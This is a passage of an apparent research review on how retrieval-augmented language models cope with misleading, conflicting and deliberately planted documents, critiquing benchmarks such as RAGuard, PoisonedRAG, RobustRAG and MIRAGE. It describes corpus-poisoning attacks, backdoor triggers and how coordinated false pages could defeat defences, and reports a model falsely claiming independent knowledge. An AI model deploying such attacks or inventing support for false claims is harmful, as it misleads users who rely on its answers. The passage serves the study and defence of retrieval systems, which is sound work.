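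Some models also invented support for the false answer. When the false answer to a question about The Hague was "Douglas County", Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska, which doesn't exist. A user who reads such a reply will think that the model's own knowledge confirms the document, when the false document is the only source. An automatic check flagged claims of independent knowledge in 15.2% of the replies in which Llama followed the document, and in 4% to 6% of such replies from the other models. About 40% of these flags were false alarms, so the true rates are lower.

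## 2025 to 2026: conflicting and misleading text taken from real sources

Most of these experiments, including RGB and ClashEval, used false documents that researchers or their software made for the test. By 2025, several groups doubted that such documents show how models cope with misleading text on the web. Zeng and colleagues, who built RAGuard, cite a sentence about the worldwide takings of the film *Titanic* in which an earlier team had changed the number. They object that the edited sentence would probably fool a person too. A reader who doesn't know the right figure can't notice the change, so the test only measures what readers remember and whether they trust their memory.

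When people write misleading text for one another, a careful reader can often notice the problem without knowing the answer in advance. For example, a post may quote true figures for the wrong year or state an opinion as fact.

Real text has a disadvantage too, because somebody has to judge whether a web page is misleading, and there is no accurate version of the page for comparison. A tester who creates the error by swapping a name knows exactly what is false, and can give the model the same passage with and without the swap.

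### Which web pages convince a model

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) used real web pages to find out why a model's answer agrees with one page rather than another. GPT-4 wrote contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and the researchers searched Google for pages on each side. They took the most relevant passage from each page and kept it only if GPT-4 and a Claude model agreed on which answer it supported. For Llama 2, this left 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

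The model then read one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and had to choose an answer. A passage's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model sides with it:

$$\mathrm{WR}(p_{\text{yes}},q)=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mathcal{P}_{q,\text{no}}}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(p_{\text{yes}},p,q)=\text{yes}]\big]$$

f is the model's answer to question q, p is an opposing passage from the set 𝒫, and 𝔼 is the average over these passages. The model saw each pair of passages in both orders, so pairing a passage that blames aspartame for cancer with ten opposing passages gives 20 trials. If the model answers "yes" in 14 of them, the passage's win rate is 70%. The win rate measures influence rather than accuracy, so no answer counts as correct.

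To find out what makes a passage win, Wan and colleagues had a Claude model edit the "yes" passages. As a control, they added only "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised it substantially. Win rates also rose with the similarity between passage and question for every model except GPT-4. Since retrievers select passages by the same kind of similarity, a page that repeats a question's wording may be more likely both to be retrieved and to win once the model reads it.

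Wan and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore features that people consider important when judging a text. The set-up probably contributed to this result. The models, all from 2023, had to answer only from the supplied text, which came without web addresses or publication dates, so they couldn't distinguish a health agency's page from a shop's. The comparison with people also relies on earlier studies of other texts. A more useful finding for developers is that the models' persuasiveness ratings of single passages hardly predicted which passages would win, so asking a model whether a page is convincing is a poor way to predict the page's influence.

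### RAGuard: political claims and Reddit posts

Wan and colleagues' questions have no agreed answers, so their experiment can't measure how often a model is wrong. RAGuard uses 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024, with verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Donald Trump made more than a third of them. Zeng and colleagues reduced PolitiFact's six-point scale to true and false, leaving out intermediate ratings. True claims make up 50.3% of the set, so guessing would be right about half the time.

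For each claim, GPT-4 wrote a few keywords, and a Google search restricted to Reddit returned up to ten posts. GPT-4 then read each post with the claim and replied that it agreed, that it disagreed, or that the post was unrelated. A post whose reply matched PolitiFact's verdict got the label "supporting", and one whose reply contradicted the verdict got the label "misleading":

| Label | Posts | Share of posts | Claims with at least one |
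|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2,685 | 16.4% | 955 |
| Misleading | 1,812 | 11.1% | 788 |
| Unrelated | 11,834 | 72.5% | not given |

The prompt told GPT-4 to reply "agree" if the post supported the claim, even indirectly, and "disagree" if it contradicted it. A "misleading" post is therefore one that GPT-4 read as supporting a false claim or contradicting a true one. Zeng and colleagues describe these labels as the effect of a post on the model's judgement, but GPT-4 could correctly report that a post contradicts a true claim without believing the post.

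Some of the posts mislead in ways that edited documents rarely do. In one case, a model treated a user's complaint, "Is it normal to be taxed this much?", as evidence that taxes had risen. In another, it used a post about a cost of $300 million to confirm a claim about $300 billion. A reader could notice either mistake without knowing PolitiFact's verdict.

The researchers tested eight models in five settings. In the first, the models had no documents. In the next two, a retriever searched all 16,331 posts and supplied the best one or the best five. In the last two, the researchers skipped the search and supplied either all the posts linked to the claim or only the misleading ones. The prompt warned that the context might be irrelevant or wrong, and the models had to reply with just "TRUE" or "FALSE". These are the accuracies in per cent for five of the models:

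| Model | No documents | 1 retrieved | 5 retrieved | All linked posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.33 | 64.80 | 65.90 | 53.22 | 45.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.51 | 70.09 | 68.58 | 52.56 | 35.98 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.98 | 66.88 | 57.81 | 50.06 | 38.25 |
| o4-mini | 63.67 | 62.76 | 63.14 | 51.88 | 33.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.50 | 59.40 | 61.37 | 61.09 | 36.81 |

### How much the RAGuard scores show

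According to the abstract, all the tested systems did worse with retrieval than without it. This is true, but o4-mini's gap with five posts is only half a percentage point, or 14 claims out of 2,648. Zeng and colleagues report no error bars. With this many claims, sampling error alone gives each score a margin of nearly 2 points either way, so o4-mini's gap could easily be due to chance. The gaps of 6 points for Claude and 12 for DeepSeek are much harder to explain by chance.

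The losses with ordinary search are surprisingly small given how often it returned misleading posts. At least one of the top five results was misleading for 44.8% of claims, yet GPT-4o lost only 1.4 points. Retrieving one post instead of five lowered that share to 21.3%, but four of the eight models did slightly better with five.

The large losses occur when models receive only misleading posts. Low scores are likely in this setting because the researchers chose posts that had pointed GPT-4 to the wrong answer, and such posts will tend to mislead similar models too. A model that interpreted every post as GPT-4 did and followed it would score 0%. GPT-4o scored 45.97%, so it judged nearly half of the claims correctly despite the posts.

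Zeng and colleagues anticipated this objection and had two other models relabel a subset of the posts. They measured agreement on the supporting and misleading labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.789 between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.650 between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Zeng and colleagues also point out that posts built around GPT-4's own mistakes should have hurt GPT-4o the most, but it lost less than the other large models.

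This makes it unlikely that a quirk of GPT-4 explains why the posts mislead. But the selection effect remains, because if models read posts in much the same way, a post that misleads one will usually mislead the others. The scores therefore measure how well models cope when given such posts, not how often Reddit would mislead them.

The baseline is also a problem, because the scores without documents cover all 2,648 claims, but only 788 claims have a misleading post. These may be harder claims, on which Reddit users and language models tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-4o got about 865 claims wrong without documents, so it could have been wrong on all 788 already, and its published scores can't show how many correct answers the posts overturned. Yigit-Sert avoided this problem by counting only questions that the model had first answered correctly without documents.

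Part of the loss also seems to come from posts that aren't misleading. Zeng and colleagues mention in an appendix that unrelated posts reduced Llama 3's accuracy to 50.2%. That is a drop of 12 points from its score without documents, nearly half the drop with misleading posts. With all linked posts, seven of the eight models scored between 50% and 54%, even though supporting posts outnumber misleading ones by about three to two. The models may have answered "FALSE" whenever the posts didn't confirm the claim, which would be right about half the time. If so, some of the errors came from cautious models being forced to choose between two answers.

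Some of Zeng and colleagues' summary figures are wrong. They give the average relative fall with misleading posts as 46.5%, which matches the average for seven of the models, but including the eighth, the very small OLMo-1B, gives 43.5%. They also write that o4-mini fell by 45.3% and DeepSeek by 47.6%, while their table implies the reverse. Neither mistake changes the overall finding.

Zeng and colleagues also tested Corrective RAG, which scores each document for relevance before the model answers and searches the web if the scores are low. It searched the web in 70.1% of cases. Llama 2 scored 50.57% alone and 37.24% with Corrective RAG and the linked posts. They conclude that existing robustness methods don't protect against misleading posts, but a relevance check can't be expected to catch a post that is on topic and wrong. They also didn't report Llama 2's score with the same posts and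 no correction, so Corrective RAG may have lowered the score or prevented a larger drop.

For comparison, four people judged 64 claims, first from general knowledge and then with one post per claim. Two had PhD-level expertise in neighbouring fields, and their accuracy was high with or without the posts. The other two knew little about politics and did better with the posts, while the models did worse. Zeng and colleagues see a significant gap between human and machine reasoning.

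The study is too small to support much of this. It had only four participants, and the paper's checklist describes them as members of the research team. Of the 64 posts, 36 were supporting, 20 were misleading and 8 were unrelated, so someone who believed every supporting or misleading post and guessed on the rest would get about 40 claims right, or 63%. The improvement of the two non-experts is therefore not evidence that they resisted misleading posts. Results for the 20 misleading posts alone would be more informative.

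RAGuard is, according to its abstract, the first benchmark to systematically assess how robust RAG is to misleading evidence. This claim is too broad, since RGB had included false documents two years earlier and ClashEval had varied how false they were. AVeriTeC, an earlier fact-checking dataset, used conflicting evidence from the real web, but it lets the model answer that the evidence conflicts, while RAGuard requires a verdict. A more defensible claim would be that RAGuard was the first to collect naturally occurring misleading posts and measure how they affect a model's verdicts.

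RAGuard's corpus also consists entirely of Reddit posts, so its results are weak evidence about political fact-checking with better sources. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reports the opposite effect of retrieval. Models without documents had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3. With curated summaries, the scores rose by 0.26 (a small Llama model) to 0.66 (GPT-4o mini). The search usually found the summary that matched the claim, which made the task much easier. Both results are plausible, and together they suggest that the choice of corpus matters more than the choice of model for political claims.

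### Real and invented health misinformation

RAGuard has no edited documents, so it can't be used to test whether they are a poor substitute for real ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds on the same health questions. The questions and real pages come from TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search engines. Human assessors had already judged whether each page was correct, credible and useful. Filtering left 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Each question had at least one helpful page and at least one harmful page that contradicted the medical consensus.

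The researchers added false pages that language models had produced by six methods. Some methods reworded a harmful page. The method called fact inversion reversed the factual claims in a helpful page, and the one called Liar wrote a page from scratch to support the wrong answer. In the main test, each model received one page at a time. A reply counted as correct if it took the right side on whether the treatment works, so a reply that took no side did not. Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the replies, and its grades agreed closely with those of GPT-4o-mini (kappa of 0.90 for COVID-19 and 0.82 for the other questions).

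These are the percentages correct for two of the six models, with neutrally worded questions:

| Page supplied | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Real, helpful | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Real, harmful | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Harmful page, paraphrased | 62.9 | 57.7 | 83.4 | 85.5 |
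| Helpful page, facts inverted | 34.5 | 37.1 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
| Written from scratch (Liar) | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

GPT-5 with a helpful page had the best score, 98.7%. Inverted pages did slightly more harm than real harmful pages on general health and slightly less on COVID-19, with differences of 3 to 9 points. Editing therefore gave a reasonably good estimate of how much harm a false page does. This doesn't show that the simplest edits work as well, because fact inversion changed a page's claims and not just one name. The Liar pages were far more harmful than any real page, which agrees with Xie and colleagues' 2023 finding that passages written from scratch convinced models more than passages with swapped names.

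Amirshahi and colleagues say the reworded pages did less harm than Liar pages because they were limited by the wording of existing material. But the reworded pages also did less harm than the real harmful pages, which have the same limitation. The rewording may have weakened the false claims. The two groups also have different numbers of pages per question, which could explain some of the gap.

Models resisted false pages about COVID-19 much better than those about other treatments, such as duct tape for warts. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models more to resist COVID-19 misinformation, which is plausible, though the study has no direct evidence for it. The real pages were news articles in one set and general web pages in the other, but this can't explain why the Liar pages about COVID-19 also did less harm, because a model wrote those from the question alone.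 Without a page, GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate on both sets, so knowing the answer doesn't fully explain the difference either.

The user's wording also affected accuracy. In one version of a question, the user presupposed the wrong answer, as in "I've heard that Dupixent can treat eczema. I don't believe that. Right?" Without any page, this wording lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health questions from 88.9% to 66.7%. Adding a helpful page raised it to 93.0%, while adding a harmful page lowered it to 32.6%.

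The confidence intervals in the study are probably too narrow. For GPT-4.1 with harmful pages on general health, the interval runs from 30.9% to 45.1%, about the width expected from 175 independent trials. But the 175 pages cover only 27 questions, and a model that is unsure about a treatment will probably be swayed by more than one of the pages about it. The added uncertainty matters little for the Liar pages, whose effect is very large, but it matters a lot for the small differences between real and inverted pages.

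A model that receives only one harmful page is in an unusually bad position, so Amirshahi and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 pairs of pages in both orders, and sets of ten extracts in which eight were helpful and two harmful, or the reverse. They report that false pages did less damage when helpful evidence was also present.

### When sources disagree for different reasons

In an ordinary search, several pages may disagree although none of them is false. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, argue that the right response depends on the reason for the disagreement. Their benchmark, CONFLICTS, has 458 questions from existing datasets, with an average of 9.2 search results each. Two annotators with training in linguistics read the results for each question, identified the kind of conflict and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the decision. The benchmark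 expects a different response to each kind:

| Kind | Questions | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the *Titanic* set sail? | One direct answer, without expressing doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
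| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the latest figure |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Disregard the false source |

A reply can therefore contain the right answer and still fail. For the *Prison Break* question, one model gave the correct date and then added the false one as though both were true. A Gemini model judged whether each reply followed the expected pattern, and its judgements matched people's in 89 of 100 cases. Separate scores measured whether the sources supported the reply's sentences and, for the 228 questions with a single correct answer, whether the reply contained that answer.

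With an ordinary prompt, models responded as expected in 59.4% to 68.3% of cases, although their replies contained the correct answer about 90% of the time. Having the model first identify the kind of conflict raised the best score to 76.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on. When the researchers told the models which kind of conflict it was, scores rose to between 87.6% and 90.6%. These scores may be close to the maximum the test can measure, since a judge that is wrong 11% of the time would probably reject some perfect replies.

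The main weakness was debated questions, where Gemini 2.5 Flash described the disagreement properly in only 36.2% of cases. It usually failed by giving only one view or clearly favouring one. Naming the kind of conflict first raised its success rate to 73.3%, so the model could describe a debate once it had recognised one. But even the best model identified the kind of conflict correctly only 65.3% of the time, compared with 35% for always answering "no conflict".

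Only five of the 458 questions involved misinformation, and the published example looks like an honest mistake. The false source gives the season's release date as 30 May 2017, which is when the last episode was shown. Cattan and colleagues think such cases are rare because search engines rank unreliable pages low. Their questions weren't a representative sample of what people ask, so little can be inferred from the exact share. But outdated pages caused conflicts twelve times as often as false ones, which suggests that a developer using ordinary web search should worry about old pages at least as much as false ones. RAGuard found misleading posts for 30% of its claims, but only by combining contentious political claims with a search limited to Reddit.

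Real misinformation is so rare that researchers who need a lot of it for a benchmark have to find a special corpus or create the misinformation themselves. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) created it for RAMDocs, the dataset introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. RAMDocs has 500 ambiguous questions, each with one to three valid answers. Asked for Michael Jordan's year of birth, for example, a model should give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. One to three web passages support each valid answer. The researchers then added up to two noise documents and up to two passages in which they had replaced the correct answer with a false one, such as 1998. This is the same kind of misinformation as in the 2021 substitution tests, but the ambiguity and the supporting passages are real.

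A reply is correct only if it contains every valid answer and none of the false ones. The best system, Llama 3.3 70B with MADAM-RAG, got 34.4% right. In this method, a separate copy of the model reads each passage and defends its answer in up to three rounds of debate, and another copy combines the results. The same model scored 32.6% when it received all the passages in one prompt, so the debate added nine correct answers out of 500 questions. The gain was 3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and nearly 6 for Qwen2.5-72B.

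These scores would be higher under a more lenient rule, because one missing or false answer is enough to fail a question. In a separate analysis of MADAM-RAG with Llama, about 68% of the answers it gave were correct. Users might well forgive a system for leaving out a second person named Michael Jordan, but not for inventing a birth year. Wang and colleagues agree that including a false answer can do more harm than omitting a valid one, but they count the two mistakes equally in their main score.

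They also tested the effect of adding more false passages. They took 200 questions with two valid answers, each supported by one passage, and added one to three passages that promoted the same false answer. The scores of the ordinary prompt and of Astute RAG, which compares passages with the model's own knowledge, both fell by 46%. With three passages for the false answer and one for each valid answer, a model that relied only on the number of sources would choose the false one. To reject it, a model needs either prior knowledge of the answer or a reason in the text to distrust the false passages, and passages made by swapping a name rarely contain a good reason.

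The newest model tested in RAGuard, CONFLICTS, RAMDocs and the health study is GPT-5, released in August 2025, and only the health study included it. Their scores may understate what 2026 models can do. *ConflictScore* (2026) introduces another measure of how models handle conflicting evidence. In one of its tests, the model is warned to watch for contradictions, reads web documents and chooses between two answers. A follow-up prompt then points out which claim in its reply the documents dispute and asks it to consider which sources are most reliable. Choosing one answer suits questions with a known answer, but choosing a side on a debated question would lower the model's score on CONFLICTS.

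## 2024 to 2026: false documents planted on purpose

Wang and colleagues wrote the false passages in RAMDocs without first testing which ones would do the most damage. Someone who plants a false page on purpose can search for the most effective one, so a tester can't rely only on how often a model resists false pages on average. Suppose a model reads 100 different false pages about the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature, one at a time, and rejects 99 of them. It resists 99% of the time on average, but an attacker can still mislead it by planting the one page it believed.

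The difference is between an average and a minimum:

$$\text{average case}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal P'}\big[M(\mathcal P')\big]\qquad\qquad \text{worst case}=\min_{\mathcal P'\in\mathcal A(\mathcal P_k,k')}M(\mathcal P')$$

Here 𝒫_k is the list of k passages that a search would return if nothing had been planted, 𝒜(𝒫_k, k′) contains every list the opponent could turn it into by planting up to k′ passages, and M is the score of the model's answer. Jia and Liang measured a limited worst case in 2017 by keeping whichever of up to five altered paragraphs lowered a program's score the most.

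If there are no limits on the attacker, the worst case is always total failure, because the attacker could fill the whole list of retrieved documents. A result therefore means little unless the tester states how many documents the attacker can add and what the attacker knows about the system. Tran and colleagues call an attack "white-box" if the attacker can inspect the internal parameters of the component under attack, and "black-box" if not. They also describe backdoor attacks, which take effect only when a trigger is present, such as a particular phrase in the question. A tester who asked only ordinary questions would miss this kind of attack.

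### Five planted texts among millions

The best-known test of this kind is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds five texts to the corpus to make the system give that answer. The attacker can't read the corpus or query the language model. In the black-box version, the attacker doesn't know the retriever either.

Zou and colleagues attacked 100 questions from each of three datasets. GPT-4 proposed the wrong answers. These are the black-box results with PaLM 2 as the generator and the five best-matching texts in its prompt:

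| Questions from | Texts in the corpus | Correct without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

The attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions that get the attacker's answer, is

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\,\mathcal E(Q_i;\mathcal D\cup\Gamma))=R_i\big]$$

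M is now the number of targeted questions, Q_i is one of those questions, and R_i is the attacker's answer to it. 𝒟 is the original corpus, Γ is the set of planted texts, and ℰ is the list of texts that the retriever returns from 𝒟 and Γ combined.

The attack success rate counts every targeted question, including those the system would have got wrong anyway. On Natural Questions, PaLM 2 answered only 70 of the 100 targeted questions correctly without the attack. The attack succeeded on 97 of the 100, so it must have overturned at least 67 of those 70 correct answers. Zou and colleagues counted successes by string matching, which overstated the rate only slightly. When they checked the replies by hand, GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

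Across eight generators, including GPT-4 and several Llama 2 and Vicuna models, the black-box rates ranged from 88% to 99%. Knowing the retriever's parameters made little difference to the attacker. The white-box rates with PaLM 2 were 97%, 94% and 90%, so keeping the choice of retriever secret gives an operator little protection.

The size of the corpus hardly matters when five texts are planted in it, because a planted text competes only with the few texts that best match the question. When Zou and colleagues used a Wikipedia collection of 21 million texts, the success rates were still 94% to 100%. On Natural Questions, the planted texts filled 96% of the five places in the prompt, so PaLM 2 received almost nothing else. This is close to RGB's test of counterfactual robustness, on which ChatGPT also did badly, which makes the high success rates less surprising.

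More worryingly, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions when Zou and colleagues raised the number of retrieved texts to 50, only about 10% of which were false. Most of the 45 genuine texts probably didn't state the answer, so the planted texts may still have outnumbered the gold documents. A low noise ratio or a low share of false documents can hide this, because the outcome depends on how many documents support each answer.

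*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and reports that its two attacks still did better than earlier ones. This limit is more realistic for a maintained corpus, and it means defenders can't count on detecting several similar texts.

An attacker must also be able to get text into the corpus and predict roughly what people will ask. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. To test a possible defence, they had GPT-4 reword each question before the search. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. The attacker therefore doesn't need to predict the user's exact words. This weakens one reason for discounting the 2023 experiment by Pan and colleagues,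 who also wrote false documents for the exact questions in their test. But Zou and colleagues planted all the texts themselves, so their success rates apply only to systems under attack and don't measure how often attacks happen.

### Retrieved and believed

Because a planted text has to be both retrieved and believed, the success rate is approximately a product, as long as the system almost never gives the attacker's answer by chance:

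$$\mathrm{ASR}\approx P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{believed}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

Suppose that an attacker plants the page about Haruki Murakami and similar pages for other questions. A credulous generator gives the planted answer 80% of the time when it sees such a page, while a sceptical one does so 20% of the time. Both can run with a retriever that returns the planted page for 90% of the questions or with one that returns it for only 5%:

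| Generator | Retriever | Retrieved | Believed once retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Returns most planted pages | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Credulous | Returns few planted pages | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Sceptical | Returns most planted pages | 90% | 20% | 18% |

A buyer who compared only the attack success rates of 4% and 18% would choose the credulous generator, although it is misled by retrieved planted pages four times as often as the sceptical one. If the buyer later changed search engines, the success rate could rise from 4% to 72% with the same language model. Reporting how often the retriever returns planted pages separately from how often those pages mislead the generator would reveal this risk.

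Zou and colleagues provide some evidence on each factor. In one comparison, the retriever returned the planted texts every time, but the texts didn't support the wrong answer, and the attack succeeded only 3% of the time on Natural Questions. In another, they planted persuasive false passages but did nothing to help the retriever find them. On HotpotQA, these passages made up 99% of the passages in the prompt, and the attack succeeded every time. On Natural Questions, they made up 48%, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. The lower rate doesn't show that the generator was better at resisting false passages on Natural Questions, since it also received fewer of them.

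The 48% can't go directly into the formula, because it is a share of the places in the prompt rather than a share of questions. On average, 2.4 of the five texts were false, but some questions will have had more and others none. A generator may well repeat a false claim that appears in three matching texts, even if it would have rejected the claim in a single text.

The choice of retriever mattered less in these experiments than in the example. With PaLM 2 on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 95% to 97% of the time across three retrievers, but all three compare vectors. Changing the rest of the system helped somewhat more. Against Corrective RAG, the attack still succeeded 78% of the time on Natural Questions, because planted texts are on topic and tend to pass its relevance check. An early search agent, which chose its own searches, gave the attacker's answer to 52% to 72% of the questions.

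### What a certificate guarantees

A defence that lowers the success rate of one attack to 5% may still fail against another. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, point out that AI security researchers have repeatedly claimed that a defence was robust, and others have then broken it with a stronger attack. Xiang, Wu and colleagues therefore designed RobustRAG, a defence for which they can prove that some answers will stay correct whatever the attacker writes.

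Their attacker knows everything about the system, including the question and the defence, and can put up to k′ passages with any content at any position in the list. For each question, they calculate a number τ, which is a lower bound on the quality of the answer:

$$M(r',a)\ge\tau\quad\text{for every response } r' \text{ possible with up to } k' \text{ planted passages}$$

Here a is the reference answer. If answers are simply right or wrong, τ is 1 when the proof shows that the answer will always be right, and 0 otherwise. Certified accuracy is the average of τ over all questions. It differs from accuracy in an ordinary attack test because the true worst case lies between the two:

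$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{worst-case accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under a tested attack}$$

Testing more attacks can lower the number on the right but never raise it. A better proof can raise the number on the left.

RobustRAG makes the proof possible by dividing the passages into small groups and having the model answer from each group separately, so a planted passage can influence only the answer from its own group. One version then counts how many answers contain each keyword, discards keywords with low counts, and asks the model to write a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version combines the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token based on each group.

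Suppose a search for the 2021 Nobel winner returns ten passages, six of which name Abdulrazak Gurnah, and each passage forms its own group. An attacker adds one passage, which pushes one of the ten off the list. At worst, the lost passage is about Gurnah, leaving five answers that name him. The planted passage can add only one answer, so "Murakami" can't appear more than once. If the software discards keywords with fewer than three mentions, only Gurnah's name can reach the final step, however persuasive the planted passage is. If there were only two passages about Gurnah, the attacker could reduce the count to one against one, and there would be no basis for a guarantee.

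The guarantee therefore requires that useful passages outnumber planted ones. Xiang and colleagues argue that no defence could do better from the passages alone, and they ignore parametric knowledge because a system that could rely on it wouldn't need to search. They focus on attacks that plant one passage among ten, which is plausible if the search engine ranks pages sensibly. But such an attack is much weaker than the one in PoisonedRAG, whose planted texts filled nearly every place in the prompt.

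On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly with clean documents and had a certified accuracy of 38%. Ordinary RAG scored 69% with clean documents and has no certified accuracy, so the defence did not reduce accuracy here when there was no attack. The 33-point gap between 71% and 38% represents answers that were correct but came without a proof that they would stay correct under attack. Accuracy in the worst case could therefore be anywhere from 38% to 71%. Xiang and colleagues report that RobustRAG reduced the success rates of actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, from over 90% to about 10%.

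Separating passages has other drawbacks. The model must process each group separately, and it can't combine facts from different groups, so accuracy should fall most on questions like those in RGB's information integration test. Larger groups make such combinations possible but weaken the protection. If ten passages form five pairs, one planted passage can spoil a fifth of the answers instead of a tenth.

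### Long answers with polluted passages

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, some from genuine passages and some from false ones, so a success rate for one chosen answer doesn't describe it well. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for long answers on 766 prompts from four datasets, one of which asks for biographies. Each model received 20 passages from web searches. Depending on the test, GPT-4o-mini had rewritten none, half or all of them to include at least one false statement, such as that the International Criminal Court is in Geneva rather than The Hague.

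Their method, also called MIRAGE, treats every sentence as a claim. A small language model judges whether sentences from different passages support or contradict one another. Each claim c then gets a score:

$$s(c)=\log(1+n(c))+0.5\cdot\text{trust}(c)+0.3\cdot\tilde r(c)$$

Here n(c) is the number of claims that support c, trust(c) depends on the kind of website (e.g. 0.9 for Wikipedia and 0.2 for a forum), and r̃(c) reflects how well the passage matched the question. The software removes claims that fit badly with the others and runs extra searches for evidence against the leading claims. If almost all the remaining links are contradictions, or if the claims come from fewer than two websites, it discards the documents and has the model answer from parametric knowledge. Otherwise it gives the model only the remaining claims.

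Eletter and colleagues scored the answers by checking each of their claims against separate web search results. The score combines the share of claims that these results support with whether the answer contains enough supported claims. These are the averages over the four datasets, out of 100:

| Model | No documents | Clean, plain RAG | Clean, MIRAGE | Half false, plain RAG | Half false, MIRAGE | All false, plain RAG | All false, MIRAGE |
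|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.88 | 85.32 | 87.56 | 53.88 | 83.43 | 39.87 | 78.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.33 | 82.69 | 83.57 | 54.40 | 80.52 | 37.69 | 73.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.62 | 70.64 | 76.36 | 41.71 | 71.91 | 25.11 | 70.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.75 | 72.11 | 78.45 | 46.64 | 74.96 | 30.89 | 71.44 |

The most useful result is the gain when half the passages were false. GPT-4o-mini scored nearly 30 points higher with MIRAGE than with plain RAG, and 7.5 points higher than without documents, so it still benefited from the genuine passages. When all the passages were false, the software blocked them for every question, so MIRAGE's scores in the last column are scores without documents. As Eletter and colleagues acknowledge, they exceed the ordinary no-retrieval baseline only because MIRAGE uses a different prompt, which tells the model to avoid speculation and state its uncertainty.

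With clean passages, the average scores rose slightly, but the software still rejected the documents for 12.8% of the questions. Such a rejection could hurt the answer to a question about recent news, which the model can't answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5-mini's score fell by about one point on two of the four datasets. For Qwen3-8B on the biographies, the paper gives two scores for plain RAG with clean passages, 62.18 in one table and 70.82 in another. MIRAGE scored 62.28, so it either made almost no difference or lowered the score by more than 8 points.

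Eletter and colleagues also ran ten other defences on the same passages. With GPT-4o-mini, all ten gave less accurate answers than the model did without retrieval, on all four datasets and even when half the passages were clean. When half the passages were false, RobustRAG did worse than plain RAG on three of the four datasets. But RobustRAG depends on useful passages outnumbering false ones, which is impossible when half are false.

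MIRAGE relies on the assumption that true claims agree across sources while false ones contradict each other. This holds in the test partly because GPT-4o-mini rewrote each passage separately, so the false versions had no common story. An opponent would plant pages that agree. Suppose two forum pages name Murakami as the 2021 winner, and only one retrieved passage, from Wikipedia, names Gurnah. Ignoring the small term for how well the passage matched, the false claim has one supporter and scores log 2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.79, while the true claim has none and scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The extra searches might still lead the software to reject the false claim despite its higher score. Eletter and colleagues mention coordinated misinformation as a limitation, and PoisonedRAG's attacker produces exactly this, with five texts supporting one answer.

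It is also unclear how MIRAGE recognised the fully false sets. When the researchers removed the requirement for at least two websites, GPT-4o-mini's score on these sets fell from 78.00 to 57.31, so the requirement must have blocked many of them. But rewriting a passage shouldn't change which website it came from, and the software kept about 41 claims per question whether the passages were clean or false. The rewritten passages may have lost their web addresses, in which case MIRAGE would have assigned them all to a single "unknown" source. A real planted page would have an address, so the software might not block it as reliably.

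### Questions that need several steps

When a question needs several facts in sequence, an error in an early step can make the later steps wrong too. In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for such questions on three datasets, with 1,000 questions from each. One question asks which cartoon character from 1934 became a university's mascot through a handshake deal with Walt Disney. The answer is Donald Duck, but a planted document says the deal was about Mickey Mouse.

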